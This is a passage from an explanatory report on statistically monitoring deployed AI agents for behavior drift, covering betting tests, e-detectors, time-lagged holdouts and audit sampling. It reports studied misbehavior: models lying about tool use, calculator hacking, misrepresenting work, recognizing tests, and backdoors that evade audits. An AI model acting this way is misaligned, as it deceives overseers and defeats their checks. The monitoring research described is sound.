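6. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the results so far to make the wealth grow as fast as possible, and return to step 2.

Suppose ε is zero and the network has learned to bet that the current agent cooperates less. It might multiply the wealth by 1.26 when only the baseline agent cooperates, by 0.74 when only the current agent does, and by 1 when they do the same. If the agents are equally cooperative, the two kinds of disagreement are equally common and the average multiplier is 1. If cooperation has fallen from 80% to 70%, it is more common for only the baseline agent to cooperate, and the wealth grows. If the network used these multipliers from the start, an alarm would take about 225 pairs of matches, about twice as long as when the company knows the normal rate. The network also needs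 time to learn the bet.

The network can test for any difference in the distribution of scores, not just in the average. It must place each bet before the result is known, because otherwise it could win against an unchanged model. Its output must also stay between −½ and ½ so that the wealth never becomes negative.

The tolerance ε is harder to interpret than the five-point tolerance used earlier. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average difference, φ(b) − φ(b′), that any allowed network could find. For yes-or-no scores, this is nearly the same as the gap in cooperation rates. Yet with ε = 0.05, the test will almost certainly miss a fall in cooperation from 80% to 70%. Even the best bet adds only about 0.013 per match to the logarithm of the wealth, while dividing by exp(ε) subtracts 0.05, so the wealth shrinks. Richter and colleagues' proof that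 the test eventually detects changes beyond the tolerance assumes that the learned bet still increases the wealth after this deduction, which is impossible here.

A company that only cares about the cooperation rate could instead multiply the wealth by 1 + s(b − b′ − 0.05), where s is a small stake. The average multiplier is then at most 1 if cooperation has fallen by five points or less. With s set to about 0.13, the test would detect a ten-point fall after about 900 pairs of matches.

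### Toxicity and translation

Richter and colleagues tried their test on toxicity, meaning rude or hateful language, and on translation quality. They scored toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic service, and translation quality with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference text.

| Case | Baseline | Current model | Tolerance | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
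| Toxicity, any change | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B | ten versions of each, fine-tuned on unsafe answers | 0 | 48 per version, up to 2,000 samples each | detected almost 80% of the time even for the versions closest to the baseline |
| Toxicity, larger changes | Llama 3 8B | five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks | 0.0038 to 0.076 | 24 per setting, up to 4,000 samples each | always detected at low tolerances, seldom or never at high ones |
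| Translation, small models | Llama 3 8B | Aya-23-8B | 0.0072 | 32 | nearly always detected after 100 samples |
| Translation, large models | Llama 3 70B | Aya-23-35B | 0.0604 | 10, up to 600 samples each | no change detected |

Each tolerance was the measured size of a change that an auditor might accept. For toxicity, the lowest tolerance was the distance between Llama 3 with its usual sampling settings and the same model with different settings, including a higher temperature. The highest was the distance to a version fine-tuned to refuse less. Five other versions were trained on unrelated tasks, including converting code to text and detecting stereotypes. One of them was more toxic than the version fine-tuned to refuse less. An auditor who tested only after safety-related updates would have missed its toxicity.

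For translation, the tolerance was the distance between Llama 3 with simple prompts and Llama 3 with prompts that included examples. For the small model, examples raised the average BLEU score only from 0.168 to 0.177, while Aya scored 0.297. The test easily detected the improvement from switching to Aya because the network can bet on changes in either direction. For the large model, examples raised the score from 0.079 to 0.121, nearly as high as Aya's 0.123. Replacing the model made about as much difference as rewording the prompt, so the test correctly raised no alarm. If the company based its tolerance on a change of wording that greatly affects cooperation, the test would likewise raise no alarm for real changes of the same size.

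To measure false alarms, Richter and colleagues compared each baseline model with itself, using different random seeds. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models over 24 runs of up to 4,000 samples. In similar checks on the ten altered versions of Llama 3, one had a rate of 8% and the others had no false alarms. With a positive tolerance, one fine-tuned model set off false alarms in three of 24 runs at two of the settings. If the true rate were 5%, three or more false alarms in 24 runs would still happen about 12% of the time, so this isn't strong evidence against the guarantee.

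They also repeated a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch of 25 samples. It gave false alarms in two of 24 runs for each of two models and in none for the third. The betting test gave a false alarm in one run for one of those two models and in none for the others. These numbers are too small to show much, and Pocock's calculation is a better reason not to repeat ordinary tests.

All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the experiments measured cooperation. The limit on false alarms doesn't depend on the model or the behavior, so it should also hold for games if the matches are independent. But the number of samples needed will not carry over, since the test detected changes in toxicity within hundreds of prompts partly because the fine-tuning had altered toxicity a lot. Nobody has shown that ordinary updates change cooperation as much.

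### Restarting the evidence after a long stable period

A single bet is slow to detect a change if the agent has behaved normally for a long time. During the stable period, the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1, but only because a few lucky gamblers win a lot while most lose nearly everything. After 500 normal matches, the typical wealth is about 0.000003. If the failure rate then rises to 30%, the gambler has to win back those losses first, so the alarm takes about 560 matches instead of 106.

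Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bet at every observation. A bet that starts just after the change has no losses to recover. The company would give a new gambler a wealth of 1 before each match and track the total wealth of all the gamblers:

Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) × Lₜ, with M₀ = 0

Here Lₜ is 1.5 after a failure and 0.875 after a success. The company needs to store only the latest total, because every gambler's wealth changes by the same factor. Keeping the largest wealth instead of the total gives the CUSUM rule from the previous section.

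This *e-detector* controls the average run length. If nothing has changed, every bet is fair, so the expected total when the company stops is at most the expected number of gamblers, which equals the expected number of matches. If the company stops when the total reaches 1,000, the average number of matches before a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000. In the example, the actual average is only slightly higher, whereas the same threshold gave the CUSUM an average run length of about 48,000. The e-detector is also faster, needing about 100 matches or fewer to detect a rise to 30%, compared with 220.

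The restarts remove the lifetime limit on false alarms. The expected total after t normal matches is t rather than 1, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. Given enough time, a false alarm is practically certain. The chance of a false alarm within the first m matches is at most m divided by the threshold. A threshold of 1,000 keeps that chance to 5% for only 50 matches. Keeping it to 5% for 500 matches takes a threshold of 10,000, which adds about 80 matches to the delay.

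Shin and colleagues note that giving the gamblers smaller and smaller starting amounts that add up to no more than 1 restores the lifetime limit. A gambler who starts later has less money and takes longer to reach the threshold, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The table compares approximate delays for a rise from 20% to 30%.

| Rule | Limit on false alarms | Delay if the change comes after 500 matches | Delay if it comes after 5,000 matches |
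|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, alarm at 20 | 5% chance over the monitor's lifetime | 560 matches | 4,700 matches |
| New bet of 1 at every match, alarm at 1,000 | average run length of at least 1,000 matches | under 100 matches | under 100 matches |
| New but shrinking bets, alarm at 20 | 5% chance over the monitor's lifetime | 300 matches | 400 matches |

If an alarm only makes the company run more matches, the second rule is probably the best choice, since a false alarm every few months does little harm. The third is better if an alarm automatically suspends the agent. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* also combines betting with restarts to catch failures that emerge late in an audit, so this combination is useful for shorter investigations too.

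### Unknown behavior before and after the change

The e-detector in the example still assumes that the normal failure rate is 20%. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, remove this assumption. Their method considers every distribution the results might have followed all along and raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence against each one.

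For the purchasing agent, the candidates are all constant failure rates from 0% to 100%. The company would run a set of restarted bets against each rate and use the smallest total. If the agent fails in 20% of matches for a long time and then in 30%, the early matches are evidence against a constant 30%, the later ones against a constant 20%, and the whole record against a constant 25%, so eventually no constant rate fits. The company doesn't have to say in advance whether it expects failures to rise or fall.

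The method can't detect a change that happens before there is any history. If an agent has failed in 30% of matches since the first day, there are no earlier results to compare against. Saha and Ramdas prove that, under certain technical conditions, if the stable period is long enough and the threshold is large, the detection delay is approximately as short as it would be if both distributions were known. One version of the method controls the average run length. Another limits the lifetime chance of a false alarm, but its delay again grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

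They also construct a version for results that depend on the previous result, as deployment results often do. It covers only the simple case where the chance of failure depends on whether the last interaction failed.

### Poor scores, unrepresentative prompts and retired models

A limit on false alarms does not ensure that the scores measure the right behavior. Richter and colleagues found that adding random noise to the toxicity scores slowed detection but did not prevent it. A scoring function that measures the wrong thing is a worse problem than noise. For example, if it counts polite messages as cooperation, the test may raise a valid alarm about a change in politeness but miss an agent that has started to cheat while remaining polite. Richter and colleagues note that measuring complex behavior such as deception is still an open problem and may be difficult from a prompt and a response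 alone.

Even a measure aimed at the right change can be insensitive to it. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated a stream of restaurant reviews in which the share mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. A detector that used a fixed measure of similarity to texts about ambiance was slow to detect the shift. Another detector, which used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions and learned which answers were changing, was much faster.

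The test compares the two models only on the prompts that the company sends, so ten thousand repeated games will not show what happens when the agent can cancel an order with a single command. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only after a particular phrase. For the same reason, the test could miss an agent that cheats only one supplier. It can also miss a difference between the two versions if both cooperate in the games because they recognize that they are being tested.

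The baseline model may also disappear. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to retired models fail. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four models for bias in startup investment decisions in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. Providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the service used for the audit. The fourth was still available under the same name but behaved differently. Facchini found that providers gave zero to six months' notice of changes, so a company can't count on having a year to compare an old model with its replacement. A baseline that changes under the same name is a particular problem for the auditing test, because the two models' scores may still match if both change in the same way.

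If the company can't keep a copy of the old model, it should at least keep that model's responses. Zhou and colleagues' e-detector compares new data with a stored sample from before the change, so it doesn't need to query the old model. In their experiments, 30 stored items were enough to control false alarms. They also tested it on clinical notes drafted by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. Detectors that learned what to measure caught the update substantially faster than those with fixed measures.

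The guarantee is weaker than the auditing test's because it holds only in the limit as the stored sample grows. Thirty items may be too few for a behavior as rare as breaking an agreement, which approved configurations do 2% of the time. The purchasing company's 500 stored matches from March would work better, as long as it still had the same scripted opponents to run the new agent against. It would have no baseline for a type of negotiation it had never tested on the old model.

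## How can one check whether an old test still predicts later behavior?

The methods in the last three sections detect changes in an agent's scores or in its breach rate. To find out whether scores from January still separate reliable configurations from unreliable ones in July, the company has to pair old scores with later outcomes and settle its predictions before seeing those outcomes.

### The time-lagged holdout

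A *time-lagged holdout* is a set of outcomes from a later period that the analyst leaves untouched until the predictions from earlier scores are final. For the purchasing agent, the study would work as follows:

1. In January, test a cohort of configurations and store each score with its date and a full description of the configuration.
2. Use past audits to turn each score into a predicted breach rate. Write down what counts as a breach and which agreements to include, then freeze all of it.
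3. Audit agreements from February, April, July and the following January, which gives lags of one, three, six and 12 months.
4. At each lag, calculate the predictive error, such as the average gap between predicted and observed breach rates.
5. Calculate the same error for a simple rival prediction, such as last quarter's overall breach rate.
6. Repeat with a new cohort every quarter, and plot the error against the lag.

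An analyst who has already seen July's breaches can easily, even unintentionally, choose a threshold or an exclusion that makes January's scores look predictive. The rival prediction is necessary because even a worthless score can have a small error if all the configurations behave alike.

The score and the outcome should also come from separate sessions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and then gave them tasks that measured risk-taking, honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias. Within a single conversation, intentions and behavior had an average correlation of 0.40, excluding implicit bias. In separate conversations, the correlation fell sharply for sycophancy but persisted for some other behavior. Some of the apparent validity therefore came from the model reading its own earlier answers. A purchasing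 agent that keeps notes on its test matches could likewise make the test seem more predictive than it is.

Machine learning researchers more often shuffle their data and split it at random, which hides a test's loss of accuracy over time. Suppose approved configurations break 2% of their agreements from January to June and 8% from July to December, after the tool update. If the analyst shuffles the year's agreements and splits them in half, both halves have a breach rate of about 5%, so one predicts the other almost perfectly. The company then expects 5% next year, although the current rate is 8%. If the analyst instead splits the data at the end of June, the predicted rate is 2% and the actual rate is 8%, which exposes the problem. Patel and colleagues regard a random split as the weakest of their three tests of whether a ranking carries over, because passing it is only weak evidence that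 the ranking does, even though failing it is strong evidence that it doesn't. Their stronger tests use different equipment and reworded tasks, so none of the three checks whether a ranking holds over time.

### Age, period and generation

A single event can make the average error grow with the lag, as if scores went stale at a steady rate. Suppose the company tests cohorts in January, March and May, and the tool update comes in July. The error jumps at a lag of six months for the January cohort, four months for the March cohort and two months for the May cohort. Averaged together, the three jumps look like a gradual increase. If the company plots each cohort separately against the calendar, it will see that all three jumps occur in July.

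Newer cohorts also tend to contain newer models, so the company has to separate the effects of the score's age, the calendar period and the model generation. It can do this by keeping some old configurations in service and retesting them.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| January and June scores of one configuration, both used to predict its July breaches | generation and period | age of the score |
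| One-month-old scores of one configuration, used to predict February and July breaches | generation and age | period |
| June scores of an old and a new model, both used to predict July breaches | age and period | generation |

Dahlke and colleagues made the first comparison with students, holding the year of the grades fixed and varying the age of the test score. If the June score really does predict an AI agent's behavior better, something in the configuration has changed, such as the agent's memory or the provider's model, unless the June score is based on more matches.

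The date of the outcome is always the date of the test plus the age of the score, so no analysis can separate the effects of all three. The company can only keep the opponents and the grader the same, so that the date of the test has no effect of its own.

### How results on dated questions age

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (October 2026), Thomas, Block and Goldblum measured how predictive error grows with the age of an evaluation. They ran 13 open models, six of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning (19 versions in all), on 12 sets of dated questions, such as patents to classify and court decisions to match with the cases they cite. They used each model's accuracy on one year's questions to predict its accuracy on a later year's.

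The error rose steadily as the gap grew from one year to eight, and also from one month to 48 in a monthly analysis. Large errors grew the most. In the monthly analysis, the 90th-percentile error was 2.5 percentage points higher at 48 months than at one month. Error grew much faster with the age of the results on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that keeps adding new problems. After merging related models into 20 families, Thomas and colleagues found an average error of about 8 points for month-old results and 19 points for year-old ones.

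Two GPT-5.6 models did worse on newer questions about scientific citations but better on newer questions about the news. A company therefore can't correct an old score by subtracting a standard amount for each month that has passed.

Thomas and colleagues also compared ways of using the past results. The usual practice is to pool everything into a single average, and it did worst:

| Prediction for the next period | Average error, yearly | Average error, monthly |
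|---|---|---|
| Average of all past results | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Latest result only | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Exponential smoothing, in which older results count progressively less | 2.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Chronos-2, a general forecasting model | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

With yearly data, the latest result is nearly as good as a forecast. Monthly results are noisier, so averaging several of them helps, and a simple weighted average does almost as well as a sophisticated model. A company that runs a few hundred matches a month could do this in a spreadsheet.

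Pooling can also lead to the wrong choice of model. In assigning scientific papers to subjects, the average of all past results was highest for Llama 3.1 70B in each of 11 years, although Qwen3 32B with reasoning was the best model in ten of them. But with monthly data, the latest result predicted accuracy better than the pooled average did, yet identified the best model less often. Most of its advantage came from reducing errors that all the models shared, such as those caused by a month of harder questions, and shared errors don't affect a ranking. Similarly, fresh scores might help the company predict its overall breach rate without helping it choose between configurations.

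These results concern task accuracy, and "age" means the date of the questions, not the date of the test. Because the models' weights were fixed, the study shows how input drift affects an unchanging model, but it can't show how quickly a cooperation score goes out of date. A prisoner's dilemma isn't dated in the way that a news question is. The company could build negotiation scenarios from each month's real orders and then run the same analysis. It should analyze each type of order separately, because a smooth curve averaged over many models and tasks can hide sudden changes in a few of them.

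### Forecasting misbehavior before a release

A model's rate of misbehavior is closer to a disposition than its accuracy is, and OpenAI has tried to forecast such rates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tool use or encouraging emotional dependence. The share of bad replies in each category served as the forecast. After the release, the same grader checked a sample of real conversations with the new model. Because the contexts were real, a detector model classified simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones, which reduces the problem of models recognizing that they are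 being tested.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 comes close to a time-lagged holdout. The researchers registered their first predictions on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the final forecasts were blind to them, though not made entirely before the release. The old conversations came from December and January and the outcomes from March 12 to 26, a lag of about six weeks to three and a half months.

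OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared predicted and actual rates across 60 pairs of a category and a release. The rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Forty of the pairs came from earlier releases, and the researchers made those predictions retrospectively. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

The 0.91 correlation is only limited evidence that the simulation predicts well, because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and supported extremism in about five. The rates for GPT-5.2, the previous model, would have been enough to predict that order. The correlation with the published GPT-5.4 rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the GPT-5.2 rates.

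Williams and colleagues formally tested whether the simulation predicted rates better than assuming "same rate as the last model", and it did not pass. The simulation beat that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score across the categories was no better. It did better where the actual rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption in eight of those 11 categories and in three of the other nine. The table shows two of its successes and two of its failures, with rates per 100,000 replies.

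| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The largest error, 21-fold, was for calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic in its browser tool while appearing to run a search. The scoring rule gives the most weight to common categories, so the overall verdict depends heavily on them. Without the fabricated-facts category, the published figures would have favored the simulation. An earlier version of the analysis miscopied the GPT-5.2 rate in that category as 74, which made the simulation look better than it was.

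The forecast's eight wins out of 11 are encouraging, but before a release a developer can't know which rates will change, only where the forecast differs from the old rate. In the published figures, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The forecast was more accurate in four of these and less accurate in the other four, so a developer who trusted the simulation whenever it predicted a big change would have been closer to the actual rate no more often than one who kept the old rate.

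Some of the error comes from the simulation's own biases, which affect every model it runs. Comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's removes much of this bias. Williams and colleagues used this comparison to predict whether rates would rise or fall, and they were right for 84% of the changes of at least 1.5-fold. In the categories for which OpenAI also had deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes, compared with seven for the difficult prompts. This suggests that the purchasing company could run the old and new configurations through the same test and predict the change in breaches rather than the level.

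### Old conversations or an unrealistic setting

A simulated forecast can be wrong because the old conversations no longer resemble what users ask, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own deployment. If these differ from the replies it gave in deployment, the difference must come from the simulated environment. If they differ from its simulated replies to the older conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, the difference must come from the age of the conversations.

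The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect that they generated replies with different software from that used for real users, and they say they have since fixed this. Conversations a few months old were thus a fairly good substitute for new ones, at least while people kept using ChatGPT in much the same way. This offers the purchasing company little reassurance, because a prisoner's dilemma is much less like a purchasing department than simulated ChatGPT is like the real one.

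A more realistic test of the purchasing agent would need simulated tools. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate tools for coding agents, using records from about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to such agents. A second model then saw pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time when the simulator could consult the original code, records of past tool calls and read-only network services, and 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these. A rate of 50% would mean that the second model couldn't tell the runs apart. Simulating suppliers would probably be harder than simulating tools, because suppliers have their own interests and remember how the agent treated them. The ChatGPT forecasts also covered only one reply at a time, whereas an agent may break an agreement weeks after making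 it.

Misbehavior rates also changed while the same model stayed in service. For the median category, rates varied more within a deployment than they changed from one deployment to the next, although the largest changes came between deployments. OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during deployments, so differences in users or topics can't fully explain the variation. Whatever the cause, one week of outcomes is a poor criterion for checking a test. If the purchasing company audits only the second week of July, it may conclude that January's scores no longer predict behavior when that week was just unusual.

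### Prompts two to three years old

Few outsiders have access to a developer's recent conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the misbehavior rates with those in real use. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. Williams and colleagues analyzed three of the models and found an average error of 2.4-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent conversations. Predictions from WildChat were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

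The WildChat estimates were much less accurate for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, which include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. They report errors about 37 times as large there as in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold they give for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two numbers must use different kinds of average, and a few extreme cases probably account for the 37. The weakness is still plausible, because about two thirds of the WildChat sample consists of conversations with at most two user messages, and hardly any involve long tasks with tools. However, GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking, an agentic failure, at about the same rate on WildChat as in real use.

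A purchasing agent works mostly in the settings where WildChat did badly. Sheahan and Carroll also ran current models on old prompts, so their result is more favorable than a test of old scores would be. A company that relies on a two-year-old score is using an old measurement as well as old prompts.

### How many units, and units of what?

Suppose the correlation between scores and later behavior was 0.5 in one cohort, and the company wants to know whether it has fallen to 0.3. The usual method converts each correlation r to

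z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

because z has nearly the same sampling error whatever the true correlation is. The two correlations become 0.549 and 0.310, a difference of 0.240 before rounding. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of units per cohort is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.240² + 3 ≈ 276

With 30 units per cohort, the chance of detecting the fall would be only about one in seven. The company needs fewer configurations if it follows one cohort through both periods and compares each configuration with itself. If breach rates in the two periods correlate at 0.6, about 130 configurations are enough.

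A unit here is anything with one score and one later outcome. If the company wants to know whether the score separates good configurations from bad ones, the units are configurations. Ten thousand matches and ten thousand audited agreements from one configuration give a single point on the graph, and you can't calculate a correlation from one point.

More episodes do make each point more accurate. Suppose true breach rates average 4%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points across configurations. With 100 audited agreements per configuration, chance adds about as much variation as the true rates have, and a real correlation of 0.5 appears as about 0.35. With 1,000 agreements each, it appears as 0.48. Auditing more agreements per configuration after that would barely improve the estimate of the correlation, so the company needs more configurations.

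*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) illustrates the difference between episodes and units. The study tested whether a model's answers to a risk survey predict how risky its advice is when users describe real dilemmas. One analysis uses 44,196 pieces of advice, but these come from just 29 models. Fish and colleagues accounted for this when they calculated the uncertainty, and the effect of the survey score was only 2.2 standard errors from zero. With 29 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.16 to 0.73.

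Can the company create 276 units by varying the instructions and settings of a few models? Kocielnik and colleagues did something similar, with about 54 combinations of temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version for each of their 11 models. This works well for asking whether the score picks up differences between versions of the same model. It works less well for comparing models, because configurations built on one model tend to resemble each other. With m configurations per model, the sampling variance grows by a factor of about

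1 + (m − 1) × a × b

where a is the correlation between scores within a model, and b is the correlation between the errors in predicting behavior. For 275 configurations built on 11 models, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the factor is 8.2, so they are worth only about 34 independent ones. Kocielnik and colleagues checked their results by resampling whole models, which takes care of the problem when there are enough models to resample.

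The company may simply want to know whether the configurations it has already approved still break only 2% of their agreements. In that case, each agreement counts as one observation. If the agreements are independent, detecting a rise to 8% requires auditing about 200 of them per period. Most companies can manage that, but it won't tell them whether the test is useful for judging the next configuration.

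### When only high scorers are approved

The company normally sees breaches only from configurations that scored at least 70%, and this makes the test look worse than it is. If every approved configuration has a similar score, the score can't explain much of the difference in their behavior. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. When selection depends only on the score, the correlation among approved configurations is

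r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all tested configurations, and u is the standard deviation of approved configurations' scores divided by that of all scores. If the scores follow a bell curve and half the configurations pass, u is about 0.60. A correlation of 0.5 then shrinks to 0.33, and one of 0.3 shrinks to 0.19. Because the gap between them also shrinks, detecting a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 takes about 670 configurations per cohort instead of 276.

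Range restriction can also make a test look outdated. If the company raises its passing threshold between two cohorts, the correlation will fall even though the test predicts as well as ever. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) similarly warns that in university admissions, the selection process affects an observed correlation as much as the trait's predictive power does. In one of its examples, mostly students who major in a science go on from the introductory course to an advanced one, which can partly mask a real connection between grades in the two courses.

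Since the company knows the scores of the configurations it rejected, it can run the formula in reverse to estimate the correlation across all configurations. The formula assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter at every score, which is doubtful for breach rates close to zero. It also fails if managers approved configurations partly for other reasons. A better solution is to let a few low-scoring configurations handle small orders, as the company did with those near 60%. However, supervisors who step in to prevent breaches will alter the outcomes.

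The company can compare predicted and observed breach rates at each score instead of relying on the correlation. Choosing configurations by score doesn't change how often those that scored, say, 85% break their agreements. If the breach rate predicted for them in January was 1.5% and the rate observed in the July audits is 6%, the relation between score and breaches has drifted, even if the range of scores is narrow.

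### The missing study of cooperation

No study appears to have scored AI agents on cooperation and then compared the scores with their conduct months later. The closest study, *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), has no such time lag. In it, 41 open-weight models played six games about coordination and shared resources. In one game, the payoff depends on the lowest effort that any player makes. The same models then worked in teams that had to analyze data and write a scientific report on a shared budget.

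Models that coordinated well in the games and invested in joint production wrote more accurate, more complete and higher-quality reports, even after controlling for several other factors, including general ability. This is evidence that games can predict performance outside games. But report quality doesn't show whether a model keeps its promises, and the teammates in these tasks shared a goal, whereas a purchasing agent and its suppliers have partly conflicting goals. The 41 models also come from only 12 families, so they provide fewer than 41 independent observations.

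Games may not work for every disposition. In the study by Fish and colleagues, the survey predicted how risky a model's advice was, but choices between lotteries, a standard tool of experimental economics, did not. They also checked the line they had fitted to the 29 models against five models released afterward, which fell loosely around it. This is the comparison of generations from the table above, with only five models. It tests whether the relation carries over to new models, but not whether an old score still predicts later behavior.

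*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) presents a set of 38 games and finds that cooperation differs between providers and between model generations. It also stresses the importance of testing whether these differences carry over to natural-language dealings with real money at stake. Adding a time lag to such a test would not be hard, because the weights of the models that Kumar and colleagues tested are public. One could save the 2026 game results, wait a year, and put the same models into new negotiations with whatever agents companies are using by then.

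## What can be done when deployment behavior is rare, seen late or graded by another AI?

The purchasing company can run test matches quickly and cheaply, but to learn whether its agent kept a real agreement, it has to wait for the delivery date and then pay someone to read the correspondence. Real outcomes are therefore the scarce data in revalidation. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found the same complaint in workshops and the literature, that human review is expensive and struggles to keep up as deployments grow.

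### Breaches that seldom happen

Approved configurations break 2% of their agreements, and the company would want to know if that doubled. With the usual 5% level and 80% power, the earlier formula for two proportions gives

7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

audited agreements per period. A company that audits four agreements a week would need about five and a half years for each period.

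A clean record also doesn't rule out a low breach rate. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of finding no breaches in 1,000 independent audits is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is still about 5% when p is 0.3%. At that rate, an agent with no breaches in 1,000 audits could break about 150 of its next 50,000 agreements.

Even that limit holds only if the company chose the 1,000 agreements at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) separates what audited cases establish by themselves from what random sampling adds. If the company made 10,000 agreements and audited 1,000 without finding a breach, the audits alone show only that the breach rate is between 0% and 90%, since the other 9,000 agreements might all be broken. Nearly all of that range becomes implausible if the 1,000 were chosen at random, but not if they were just the ones a manager had time to audit.

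The company can find more breaches per audit by looking where they are likely. Suppose that 1,000 of its 10,000 agreements involve a dispute, with a breach rate of 11%, and that the other 9,000 are routine, with a rate of 1%. It audits 500 of each and finds 55 breaches among the disputed agreements and five among the routine ones. The raw rate is 6%, three times the true one, so each audit has to count in proportion to the number of agreements it represents:

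- Each disputed audit represents two agreements, so 55 breaches become 110.
- Each routine audit represents 18 agreements, so five breaches become 90.

The total is 200 breaches in 10,000 agreements, or 2%. This method is called *inverse-probability weighting*, because each weight is one divided by the chance of being audited. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns that small chances of being audited produce large weights. Here, one more breach among the routine audits would raise the estimate by 0.18 percentage points.

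This split lowers the standard error for the disputed agreements from about 3.1 points to 1.4, but the standard error of the overall estimate falls only from 0.44 to 0.42. To improve the overall estimate further, the company needs a better predictor of risk. If a risk score could place 80% of the breaches in 5% of the agreements, about 370 audits divided well between that 5% and the rest would be as precise as 1,000 random ones.

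Pinterest samples this way every day to estimate how often users see content that violates its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that weighting the sample by a risk score as well as by views turned up 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. Every item keeps some chance of selection, however low its score. In simulations, making the risk score worse widened the confidence interval by up to 63% but did not bias the estimate. Relying too heavily on the score also widened the interval, and the most extreme setting made it 2.9 times as wide as the recommended setting did.

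An agent that finds a new way to cheat could cause the same problem. Because the company built its risk score from old breaches, the score would rate the new ones as safe, so few of them would enter the sample and each would carry a large weight. The estimate would still be right on average but could vary widely from quarter to quarter. A company should therefore reserve a good share of its audits for agreements that look safe.

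Stratifying also requires knowing which group an agreement belongs to. *ProxyGuard* (2026) calculates that finding 500 records from a group that makes up 2% of the population may require screening about 25,000. The company can easily find disputes in its files, but if suppliers don't disclose that they use AI negotiators, it would have to read a lot of correspondence to identify the agreements that involved them.

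### Breaches that come to light late

Recent agreements look safer than old ones because there has been less time for anything to go wrong. Suppose that a quarter of breaches come to light within one month of signing, half within two months, three quarters within three and all of them within four. The true breach rate doubles for agreements signed from May onward. At the end of June, the company sees this:

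| Signed at the start of | Months of follow-up | True breach rate | Breaches found so far | Found within one month of signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4 | 2% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| April | 3 | 2% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| May | 2 | 4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| June | 1 | 4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

June's agreements are twice as risky as March's, but June looks safest when months are judged by the breaches found so far. The doubling is clear in the last column, which gives every month the same follow-up.

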